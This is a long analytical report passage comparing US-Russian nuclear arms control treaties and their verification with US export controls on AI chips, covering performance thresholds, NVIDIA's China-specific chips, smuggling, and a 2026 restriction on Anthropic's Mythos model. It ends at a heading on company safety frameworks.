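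The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the US 846. Satellites alone could not verify the ban, because many of the missiles were carried on trucks that could be hidden in sheds. Moscow had resisted outside inspection for decades, but Mikhail Gorbachev let Americans visit missile bases, watch the destruction and live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk to check what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A total ban was also easier to verify than a limit of, say, 500 missiles, because inspectors had to find only one missile to prove a violation.

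In July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union returned to limiting long-range weapons with START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. It allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Each type of missile counted as a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more than that number. When the Soviet Union broke up five months later, these weapons were spread across four of its republics, and all four joined the treaty through a protocol. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine then gave up the weapons on their soil. US teams had carried out more than 600 inspections by the time START I expired in December 2009.

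Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START, again a treaty between two states, in April 2010. The treaty text in NTI's *New START Treaty* limits each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each government could choose its own mix of forces within those limits.

### Data, notifications and inspections

In addition to satellites, New START relied on data exchanges, notifications and inspections, each of which helped to check the others. Twice a year the two sides exchanged databases that listed their missiles, bombers and bases, with the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between exchanges, they notified each other whenever a weapon moved or changed status, such as when a bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours. In the treaty's first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's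 *New START*, the two countries exchanged 1,800 notifications and each carried out 18 inspections, the most the treaty allowed.

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and the other eight for stored, converted and dismantled weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the procedure at a missile base. The hosts first declared how many re-entry vehicles, the cones that each shield one warhead during descent, were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their shape, so inspectors learned the number without learning the design.

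Counting one missile at a time sounds feeble, but a government that falsified its declarations could not know which missile the visitors would choose. If it misstated the load on a fraction *f* of its missiles, and inspectors checked *n* missiles at random, the chance that they would find at least one false declaration is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If the figures are false for one missile in ten and there are ten inspections a year, *P* is about 65 per cent in the first year and 88 per cent over two. If they are false for one in fifty, *P* is 18 per cent in the first year. Real inspections were less random, because inspectors could not reach submarines at sea. Still, the scheme was much better at exposing a large violation than a small one, and a few extra warheads would make little military difference with arsenals of this size.

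The two sides completed 328 inspections under New START. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

### The bomber that counted as one

New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried, but it counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts a bomber's maximum load at 16 to 20 weapons.

A sample arsenal with 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads sits exactly at two of New START's limits. It includes 60 bombers, the number of nuclear-capable B-52s and B-2s that New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* gave for the US at the time.

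| Part of the arsenal | Number | Warheads by the treaty's count | Warheads with each bomber carrying 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 240 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| Heavy bombers | 60 | 60 | 960 |
| Total | 700 | 1,550 | 2,450 |

The arsenal complies with the treaty but could carry 900 more warheads than the limit. With 20 weapons on each bomber, the excess would be 1,140. The rule also gives the country an incentive to shift towards bombers. If it replaces a submarine missile carrying four warheads with a bomber that can carry 16, its treaty count falls by three while its capacity rises by 12.

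Critics immediately challenged the treaty's counting rule. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called it "fake" and pointed out that it was unfair to describe the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads as a 30 per cent cut from the limit of 2,200 in the 2002 Moscow Treaty. New Paradigms Forum doubted that the treaty would require any reduction in deployed warheads.

They were right about the arithmetic, but an exact count was difficult. In normal times neither side kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector at an air base would have found none on the planes. Counting the weapons meant for the bombers would have required opening storage bunkers, which both militaries guard closely, and deciding which bombs belonged to which aircraft. Counting each bomber as one weapon required only counting the bombers. Many strategists also worry less about bombers because they take hours to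 reach a target and a government can call them back, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack.

START I, by contrast, overcounted warheads. Under its fixed numbers, the US reported more than 5,900 warheads in July 2009, when the Pentagon said it had fewer than 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Neither rule produced a true total, but each side knew roughly how far off the figures were. Rivals can accept such a rule because both get the same number and can tell when it rises, whereas a more accurate definition that nobody can check gives them something new to dispute.

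The larger omission was shorter-range weapons. The INF Treaty banned some missiles in this category, but none of these treaties covered the rest. Russia has far more of these weapons than the US. Officials discussed possible limits in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), but no agreement followed.

### Enforcement by reciprocity

No treaty in the series gave a third party power to punish a violation. If the two sides' joint commission could not settle a dispute, the injured side could suspend its own obligations or withdraw. Each government complied because a violation could lead the other to abandon its own limits.

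A standard model of repeated dealings shows when that prospect is enough. Suppose a government gains *c* in each year that both sides comply, *b* in each year that it cheats unnoticed, and *d* in each year after the treaty has collapsed, where *b* is larger than *c* and *c* larger than *d*. It values next year at a fraction *δ* of this one. If the rival notices the cheating after *T* years and never complies again, honest behaviour pays as long as

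$$\delta^T \ge \frac{b-c}{b-d}$$

With invented values of 5, 3 and 1 for *b*, *c* and *d*, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the rival notices within one year, the government needs to value next year only half as much as this one. If the rival takes five years, the government needs to value next year 87 per cent as much. Inspection therefore partly replaces the court or police force that would enforce an agreement elsewhere, because it brings the penalty closer. The model does not explain how to restrain a government that decides it would be better off without the treaty, since the threat of losing the treaty would not deter it.

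In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. He wanted a national missile defence against states such as North Korea and Iran, and did not base the withdrawal on any accusation of Russian cheating. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. START II had never taken effect, so Russia's retaliation had little immediate effect on the United States.

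The INF Treaty ended over an alleged breach. From 2014 the US accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile of forbidden range, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2001, so neither side could use them to check the other's claims. The US announced its withdrawal in February 2019, Russia suspended the treaty in response, and the treaty lapsed that August. Withdrawal punished Russia by allowing the US to build missiles of the forbidden range, but it also let Russia deploy its own openly.

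New START broke down in stages. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission that November. In January 2023 the US found Russia in breach, and in late February, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation. The treaty has no clause on suspension, and the US called the suspension legally invalid.

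The US response to Russia's violations was unusually careful. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists the steps it took. The US withheld its March data once it was sure Russia would not send any, and in June it stopped most notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It said it would reverse these measures if Russia returned to compliance. It also kept observing the treaty's limits, published its own totals, and continued to warn Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, but Russia did not resume compliance.

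Russia said it was still keeping to New START's limits, though by then nobody could confirm this. In its 2025 report, the State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not breached the limits on a large scale in 2024, but said it may have exceeded 1,550 warheads by a small number for part of the year. So both arsenals probably stayed at or near the ceiling for three years after inspections had become impossible. This suggests that each side still saw some value in the other's restraint, although Russia was also fighting an expensive war and may not have wanted more warheads.

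The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) complained in a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that Russia had violated the treaty while the US remained bound by it. Reciprocity allows this for a while, because an injured party that retaliates in full loses the treaty's remaining benefits, but holding back leaves the violator better off.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep the numerical limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently gave no answer before the treaty ran out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the day it expired, he called instead for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

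It briefly seemed that an informal arrangement might fill the gap. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But later that February, a US official said he knew of no informal understanding to keep the limits (Antiwar.com, *State Department Official*). Even a real six-month deal would have run out in August. In September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

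On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the US, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. Its passage on nuclear weapons has two sentences in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the second promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. There is no timetable and no mention of arms control talks, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the five nuclear-weapon states have held a formal dialogue since 2010 with no tangible result on arms control.

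Russian officials quickly played down the declaration. Kommersant reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, the day after the summit, saw no grounds to expect formal bilateral or trilateral talks. On 5 December, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that returning to the old agreements would hardly be useful, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026).

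As of early December 2026, nothing has replaced New START, and no treaty limits the size of the US or Russian arsenal. Part of the difficulty is that neither government still thinks the talks should include only the two of them. The US wants to include China, which refuses because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Lavrov says that if China is included, Britain and France must be too, because they are American allies. Each demand is reasonable from the position of the government making it, but together they would turn a negotiation between two countries with roughly equal arsenals into one among five with very unequal arsenals.

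The arsenals will not necessarily grow now that the limits have ended, but both sides have room for more warheads on their existing missiles and can add them faster than they can build new missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, warned Congress that Russia could get ahead in a race to add warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

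### Whose consent

In the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union held more than 95 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, and the United States and Russia still hold nearly 90 per cent. An agreement between two governments could therefore cover most of the danger, and a worldwide conference would have brought in very few additional warheads despite its many more participants.

In the US, the treaties also needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate. New START passed by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, and the Russian parliament approved it in January 2011. The Senate requirement constrained presidents. President Carter signed a second SALT treaty in 1979 but shelved it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on it. Soviet ratification meant much less, because the legislature approved what the leadership sent it. The US requirement applied only to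 joining a treaty, and George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty and Trump left the INF Treaty without a Senate vote.

No other state had a vote at any stage, although a full nuclear exchange between the superpowers would have killed people almost everywhere. West Germans lived with American intermediate-range missiles on their territory and Soviet ones aimed at it. They gained a great deal from the INF Treaty, and their government had lobbied hard over its terms, but Washington and Moscow decided whether to sign it and, later, whether to end it. America's European allies were not parties to New START either, though the think tank RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) warns that losing this last treaty could weaken confidence in the American promise to defend them with nuclear weapons.

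Outsiders also saw only part of the information the treaty produced. Each side could publish its own data and the overall totals, but it needed agreement in the treaty's private commission to release most of the other side's data. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard of accountability, the treaty let the two governments hold each other to account quite well but gave the rest of the world almost no way to do so. New START's preamble mentions the parties' disarmament duty under Article VI of the NPT but gives other states no means of enforcing it.

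Bilateral treaties are easier to defend by their results, since for most of this period the alternative was no treaty. American and Russian cuts account for almost all of the fall in the world's stockpile since the 1980s. Not all of that was due to the treaties, since the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for such large arsenals and some of the cuts were unilateral. But the treaties let each side reduce its arsenal while watching the other do the same.

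### The regime on the four measures

In US-Soviet arms control, unlike under the NPT, the two states that made the rules were also the ones bound by them. The exception was START I, which had five parties after the Soviet Union collapsed, including three that joined to give up their nuclear weapons. The treaties also affected the rest of the world, which was not party to them.

The United States and the Soviet Union shared authority evenly, with an *N* of 2. But either could end the whole arrangement alone, which a measure of voting power does not reflect.

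The treaties were legally binding and very precise, and the two sides delegated almost nothing to third parties. Either country could leave New START with three months' notice, and the main consequence was the other's response. This arrangement kept limits in place for decades while both governments wanted them, but it could not preserve them once one government changed its mind or a treaty expired.

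The regime's legitimacy came from its results and from the consent of the two states it bound. Everyone else had to hope that US and Soviet interests matched their own, as they mostly did on avoiding nuclear war.

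## Chip export controls

During the Cold War, the US and its allies also tried to stop the Soviet Union from buying Western technology for its weapons. They did this through a committee of which the Soviet Union was not a member. US controls on AI chips grew out of that practice, but the US now writes the rules alone.

### From CoCom to acting alone

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began in 1949 and had 17 members by its end, mostly NATO states. It kept separate lists for nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses (Ford, 2022, *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*). Exporting the most sensitive items to the Communist bloc required every member's agreement. Members enforced the lists through their own laws, with uneven results. In the early 1980s, for example, companies in Japan and Norway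 sold the Soviet navy equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

CoCom's restrictions changed with its members' alliances. Before 1972 they were tougher on China than on the Soviet Union, but by 1983 CoCom had reclassified China as a "friendly, nonaligned country". The restrictions were never general rules by Ruggie's test, since whether a machine could be legally exported depended on who bought it.

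CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. The arrangement's 42 members, including Russia, agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each decides its own export licences and none can veto another's sale. Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, argues that the arrangement's founders assumed rivalry between great powers was over. They designed it to keep weapons from Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and it is poorly suited to competition with China or Russia.

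The number of governments writing these export rules rose from 17 to 42 after the Cold War, but on 7 October 2022 the US began controlling AI chip exports alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes the new licence requirement as "unilateral". The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, promised to replace it with a multilateral control if one of the existing groups adopted one. Wassenaar was unlikely to do so because it needs consensus among its members, including Russia, which had invaded Ukraine eight months earlier and had no reason to help.

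The bureau also wanted to move quickly, later explaining that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. The bureau had already sent notices to the chip designers NVIDIA and AMD in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, so some restrictions applied to them before any public rule existed.

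The United States could act alone because so few companies make the essential parts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers. An American ban on a nuclear component would mostly send buyers to other suppliers, but in 2022 a Chinese company that could not buy from NVIDIA had no equally good alternative.

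### How the controls work

A chip needs a licence if its calculated performance passes a threshold and it is going to a listed destination. In 2022 the listed destination was mainland China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added Macau the following January. The exporter applies to the bureau, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Most applications for China faced a "presumption of denial", meaning the bureau would refuse unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to.

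Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so controls only on shipments from the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule covers them by treating a foreign-made item as subject to US law if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so a Taiwanese factory may need permission from Washington to sell a chip to a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States.

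A separate control requires American citizens and permanent residents to have a licence to support the making of certain advanced chips in China, even when no American goods are involved. One commenter objected that many of these people had never lived in the US and might face discrimination from foreign employers. The bureau replied that being a "U.S. person" brings responsibilities as well as benefits.

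The Entity List names companies and institutions that need a licence for goods that others could buy freely. A committee of several departments can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. The 2022 rule extended the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. The bureau believed four of them were involved with supercomputers used in nuclear explosive activities.

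End-use controls cover what the buyer does with a product. An otherwise uncontrolled part can need a licence if the seller knows that it is going into a Chinese supercomputer. American officials also visit some buyers to check whether the goods are at the declared location, which in China requires the government's cooperation. Under a policy announced on the same day as the chip rule, the bureau can begin the process of adding a company to the Entity List if its government blocks a visit for 60 days. The bureau has only about a dozen officers stationed abroad, and unlike the IAEA's inspectors, they do not audit a country's whole stock.

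Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The bureau can also impose civil fines and bar a company from dealing in American goods. In 2023 Seagate, an American hard drive maker, agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to the Chinese company Huawei, which violated the foreign direct product rule.

### The threshold and the chips designed to pass under it

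The bureau measures a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP). If *T* is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on, then

$$\text{TPP} = T \times b$$

The official formula counts each combined multiplication and addition as two operations, as manufacturers' data sheets do. Multiplying by *b* matters because a chip processes short numbers faster than long ones. The A100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, according to its data sheet (NVIDIA, 2021). Both figures give a TPP of 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800.

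NVIDIA's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the apparent speed. The export rule excludes this shortcut, so the correct rate is about 989.5 trillion. That gives the H100 a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, more than three times the rule's threshold.

The 2022 control covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The reasoning was that training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so slow connections would make a cluster less useful. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These chips matched the A100 and H100 on the calculations used in AI but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so NVIDIA could legally sell them to China without a licence.

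The bureau closed this route in October 2023. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it explained that it had learned of uncontrolled chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It dropped the connection test and added a second measure, performance density, which divides TPP by the area *A* of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres:

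$$\text{PD} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{A}$$

The density threshold makes it harder to avoid the controls by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. The A100 has an area of about 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.0. If NVIDIA divided it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the density would still be 6.0. All three would be controlled, because the 2023 rule covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Four equal chips would have a TPP of 1,248 each and fall outside the rule, but a cluster would then need many more chips and connections to do the same work.

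A lower tier covers weaker data-centre chips. It starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. An exporter could still send these to China if it notified the bureau first and the bureau raised no objection within 25 days.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
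| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

Within weeks, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* reported that NVIDIA planned three new chips for China, of which the H20 was the most powerful. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is only 32 points below the lower tier's first threshold, and its density of 2.9 is too low to meet the second. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, described the new chips as "perfectly straddling the line".

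The H20 was up to 6.69 times slower than the H100 on AI work, according to Tom's Hardware. But neither formula includes memory, and a chip answering users' questions, a task known as inference, often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimated in *The H20 Problem* that the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. Inference has also become more important to building better models. With a precise threshold, exporters know exactly what they may sell, but designers also know which features they can leave at full strength.

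### Allies, tiers and reversals

The 2023 revision also widened the list of destinations to dozens of countries beyond China, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. The bureau would normally approve sales to most of them, but it would refuse companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. It had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

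Controls on chips would achieve less if China could buy the machines to make its own. American companies make many of these machines, but the most advanced ones for printing circuits come from the Dutch company ASML, and Japan makes other important equipment. After months of American pressure, the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their own export rules in 2023, though neither named China in them. Both kept authority over their own licenses and had no vote on the American rules.

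The most ambitious version of the controls never fully took effect. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. The US and 18 close partners had few restrictions, countries under arms embargoes had almost no access, and everyone else faced limits. Each country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. That equals roughly 50,000 H100s (each with a TPP of 15,832), enough for one large data centre at the time.

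The diffusion rule put ten members of the European Union in the top tier but left others, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle tier. The European Commission protested that this divided the EU's single market. NVIDIA also objected to the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times in 2025. In April the government told NVIDIA it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, in July it promised to grant licences, and in August NVIDIA agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese regulators then discouraged or blocked purchases of the chip. In November Trump refused to allow sales of a reduced version of Blackwell, NVIDIA's newest generation of chips. In December he approved the H200, an H100 with more memory, in return for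 25 per cent of sales. In January 2026 the bureau replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000, more than four times the original threshold, and memory speed below a set limit.

Chinese companies could use chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on this problem in October 2023 and issued a rule three years later. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

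Members of Congress have tried to make export policy harder for a president to change. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it from the 2025 defence bill. A later proposal would let Congress block chip sales to China as it can block arms sales. In early December 2026 Congress was again considering stricter controls in the annual defence bill, but The Washington Sun's headline, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), suggests that the president holds the initiative.

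The US has also begun to build a group of partners again. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an AI supply chain initiative, with Japan, South Korea and several other countries. The *Pax Silica Declaration* affirms shared aims, such as more reliable supplies of minerals and chips, but on export controls it affirms only the "importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". It has no list of controlled goods, no voting rule, no inspections and no penalty for a member that ignores it. The partners have agreed mainly to coordinate, and they cannot veto one another's sales as CoCom's members could.

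### The June 2026 restriction on Mythos and Fable 5

The controls reached AI models themselves in 2026. The diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of some very large models (the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run). That requirement disappeared with the rest of the rule. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it had withheld from general release, and later offered the public a derivative, Fable 5.

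On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed an export restriction covering all access to both models, according to Rinehart (2026) in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. Ten days earlier an executive order had created a classified process for testing advanced models. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks in its models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. The mention of future models matters most because it extends the arrangement beyond the two products the department had restricted.

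Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime" and accuses the department of strong-arming the company. He argues that companies remain nominally free to release models, but that this freedom increasingly depends on standards that officials write in secret. The government had a reasonable case for wanting to examine a model it considered dangerous before more people could use it, but its method gave other developers little guidance. A chip designer can calculate a chip's TPP to find out whether it needs a licence. Anthropic had no published threshold to check its model against, and its account of what it changed was vague.

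By Abbott and colleagues' measures, Anthropic's commitments are imprecise and no independent body interprets them. The commitments have force because the department can reimpose the restriction. A single government used a tool designed to control sales abroad to obtain promises about how an American company would develop and release its products.

### Evidence on the controls' effects

China has far less computing power for AI than the US. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than NVIDIA, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the national gap, since China could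 spread its chips over more sites, but these chip constraints apply to China as a whole.

National estimates agree that selling chips to China would shrink the US lead in AI computing power. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* (2025) put China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 per cent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. It estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the US would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on Chinese demand and on how low a numerical precision AI companies can use. An earlier IFP estimate gave a lead of 31 times without exports, and under four times if China could buy the cut-down Blackwell chip.

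These figures are forecasts by an organisation that wants strict controls. They do not isolate the effect of the chip rules, because China's shortage also comes from the controls on manufacturing equipment and from older weaknesses in its chip industry. Still, the forecasts make it hard to argue that access to American chips no longer matters. In the same report, IFP found that the H200 had about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's best chip at the time, and Huawei did not plan to match it before late 2027.

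Smuggling weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, close to the 150,000 H100s that IFP counted at xAI's Colossus data centre in mid-2025. The wide range shows how little anyone can verify about a chip after its sale. No agency accounts for AI chips as the IAEA does for nuclear material.

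Chinese models have remained much closer to American ones than the gap in computing power would suggest. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 from the previous year. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on about 2,000 H800s, chips that NVIDIA redesigned to comply with the 2022 rule. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones.

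Opponents take this as proof that the controls failed, and add that shortages pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. But DeepSeek used chips that the first rule allowed, and later models benefited from smuggled and rented chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. The gap might also have been smaller without controls, though nobody can check this.

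The November 2026 rule will be a better test because it closes off a large legal source of computing power. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Companies hurt by a rule may exaggerate its effects or hide them from investors. The evidence so far suggests that the controls have limited how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run more than the quality of the best Chinese model.

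### Security and consent

The United States defends the controls by pointing to the chips' dangerous uses. In 2022 the bureau listed nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military decision-making and mass surveillance among the uses that concerned it. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately shares technology between companies and the armed forces, so a seller cannot rely on a buyer's promise of civilian use. Controlling all powerful chips is cruder than controlling only sales to military buyers, but by this reasoning it is the only method that works.

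A state also has a strong claim to decide what its own companies may sell, particularly to a military rival, and no country has a right to buy another's best technology. Congress gave the bureau its powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the controls have democratic authority within the US.

This defence is weaker when the seller is a foreign company. The United States answers that companies accept conditions when they choose American tools, and that a basic version of the foreign direct product rule has existed since 1959. But manufacturers had installed billions of dollars' worth of those tools before 2022 and could not replace them when the conditions changed, so, like Buchanan and Keohane's weak democracy, they had no practical way to stay out.

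Foreign companies could at least comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 responses to the first rule and answered them point by point. One commenter warned that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule. After exporters complained that they could not apply one catch-all provision, the bureau replaced it with a specific list, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) later corrected errors in the revision. But the comments and revisions came after the first rule was in force, and the 2018 act largely shields the bureau's decisions from ordinary court review.

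American companies mostly object to the cost. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He argues that China will build its own chips anyway, so the US should keep Chinese developers dependent on American ones. IFP replies that Beijing will support its own chipmakers whatever Washington allows. Those chipmakers will not be able to meet demand for years, so American sales would add to China's total supply rather than replace Chinese chips. IFP has the better argument for the next year or two, but Huang may be right in the longer run if the controls create a competitor by giving Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have had.

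China rejects the security argument and calls the controls an attempt to hold back its development. In December 2022 it brought a complaint at the World Trade Organization. The US answered that the organisation could not review its national security judgements, so the complaint has produced no ruling. China has had more success with controls of its own. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) describes China's restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. In October 2025 China claimed authority over some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earth metals, much as the US does over goods made with American tools. The two governments suspended several of their newest controls in a trade truce the following month.

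The Strategist also distinguishes between keeping a rival from getting ahead and keeping a dangerous technology under control everywhere, though people often call both "containment". The NPT served the second purpose well enough that the Soviet Union helped write it. The chip controls mainly serve the first, so they give China no reason to help enforce them and make cooperation on the second harder.

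The revenue-sharing deals further damaged the American case. If an H200 would help the Chinese military, a 25 per cent payment to the US Treasury does not make the chip less useful. The administration could reply that it allowed only older chips, whose risk it judged acceptable, and that the payment was a separate benefit. But the H200 had until then faced a presumption of denial on security grounds. Allies that Washington had asked to give up sales for security could fairly ask what had changed.

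### The regime on the four measures

One government, that of the United States, makes the chip rules, but chip designers, factories, equipment makers and cloud companies in many countries must follow them. Few of those bound by the rules can vote in American elections. The rules also affect Chinese researchers and patients with no connection to the military, and people whom Chinese surveillance or weapons might harm.

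Authority is more concentrated than in either nuclear regime, with an *N* of 1. Several departments review licences and can disagree, so the bureau does not decide everything alone. But the president can overrule them all, as the policy changes on the H20 and H200 showed.

Chip export controls are more binding on companies than any other regime considered so far. They are legally enforceable and precise to a few points of TPP, and violators can go to prison. A company can escape them only by giving up American technology. But the US government can change them at will, as it did when it withdrew the diffusion rule before companies had to comply.

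The legitimacy of the chip export controls rests on American law and on the security benefits that the US claims for itself and its allies. The domestic legal basis is solid, and there is some evidence for the benefits, though it is mixed. The controls depend more on other countries' need for American technology than on their consent, and that need shrinks as China learns to make more of its own chips.

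## Company pledges and safety frameworks since 2023

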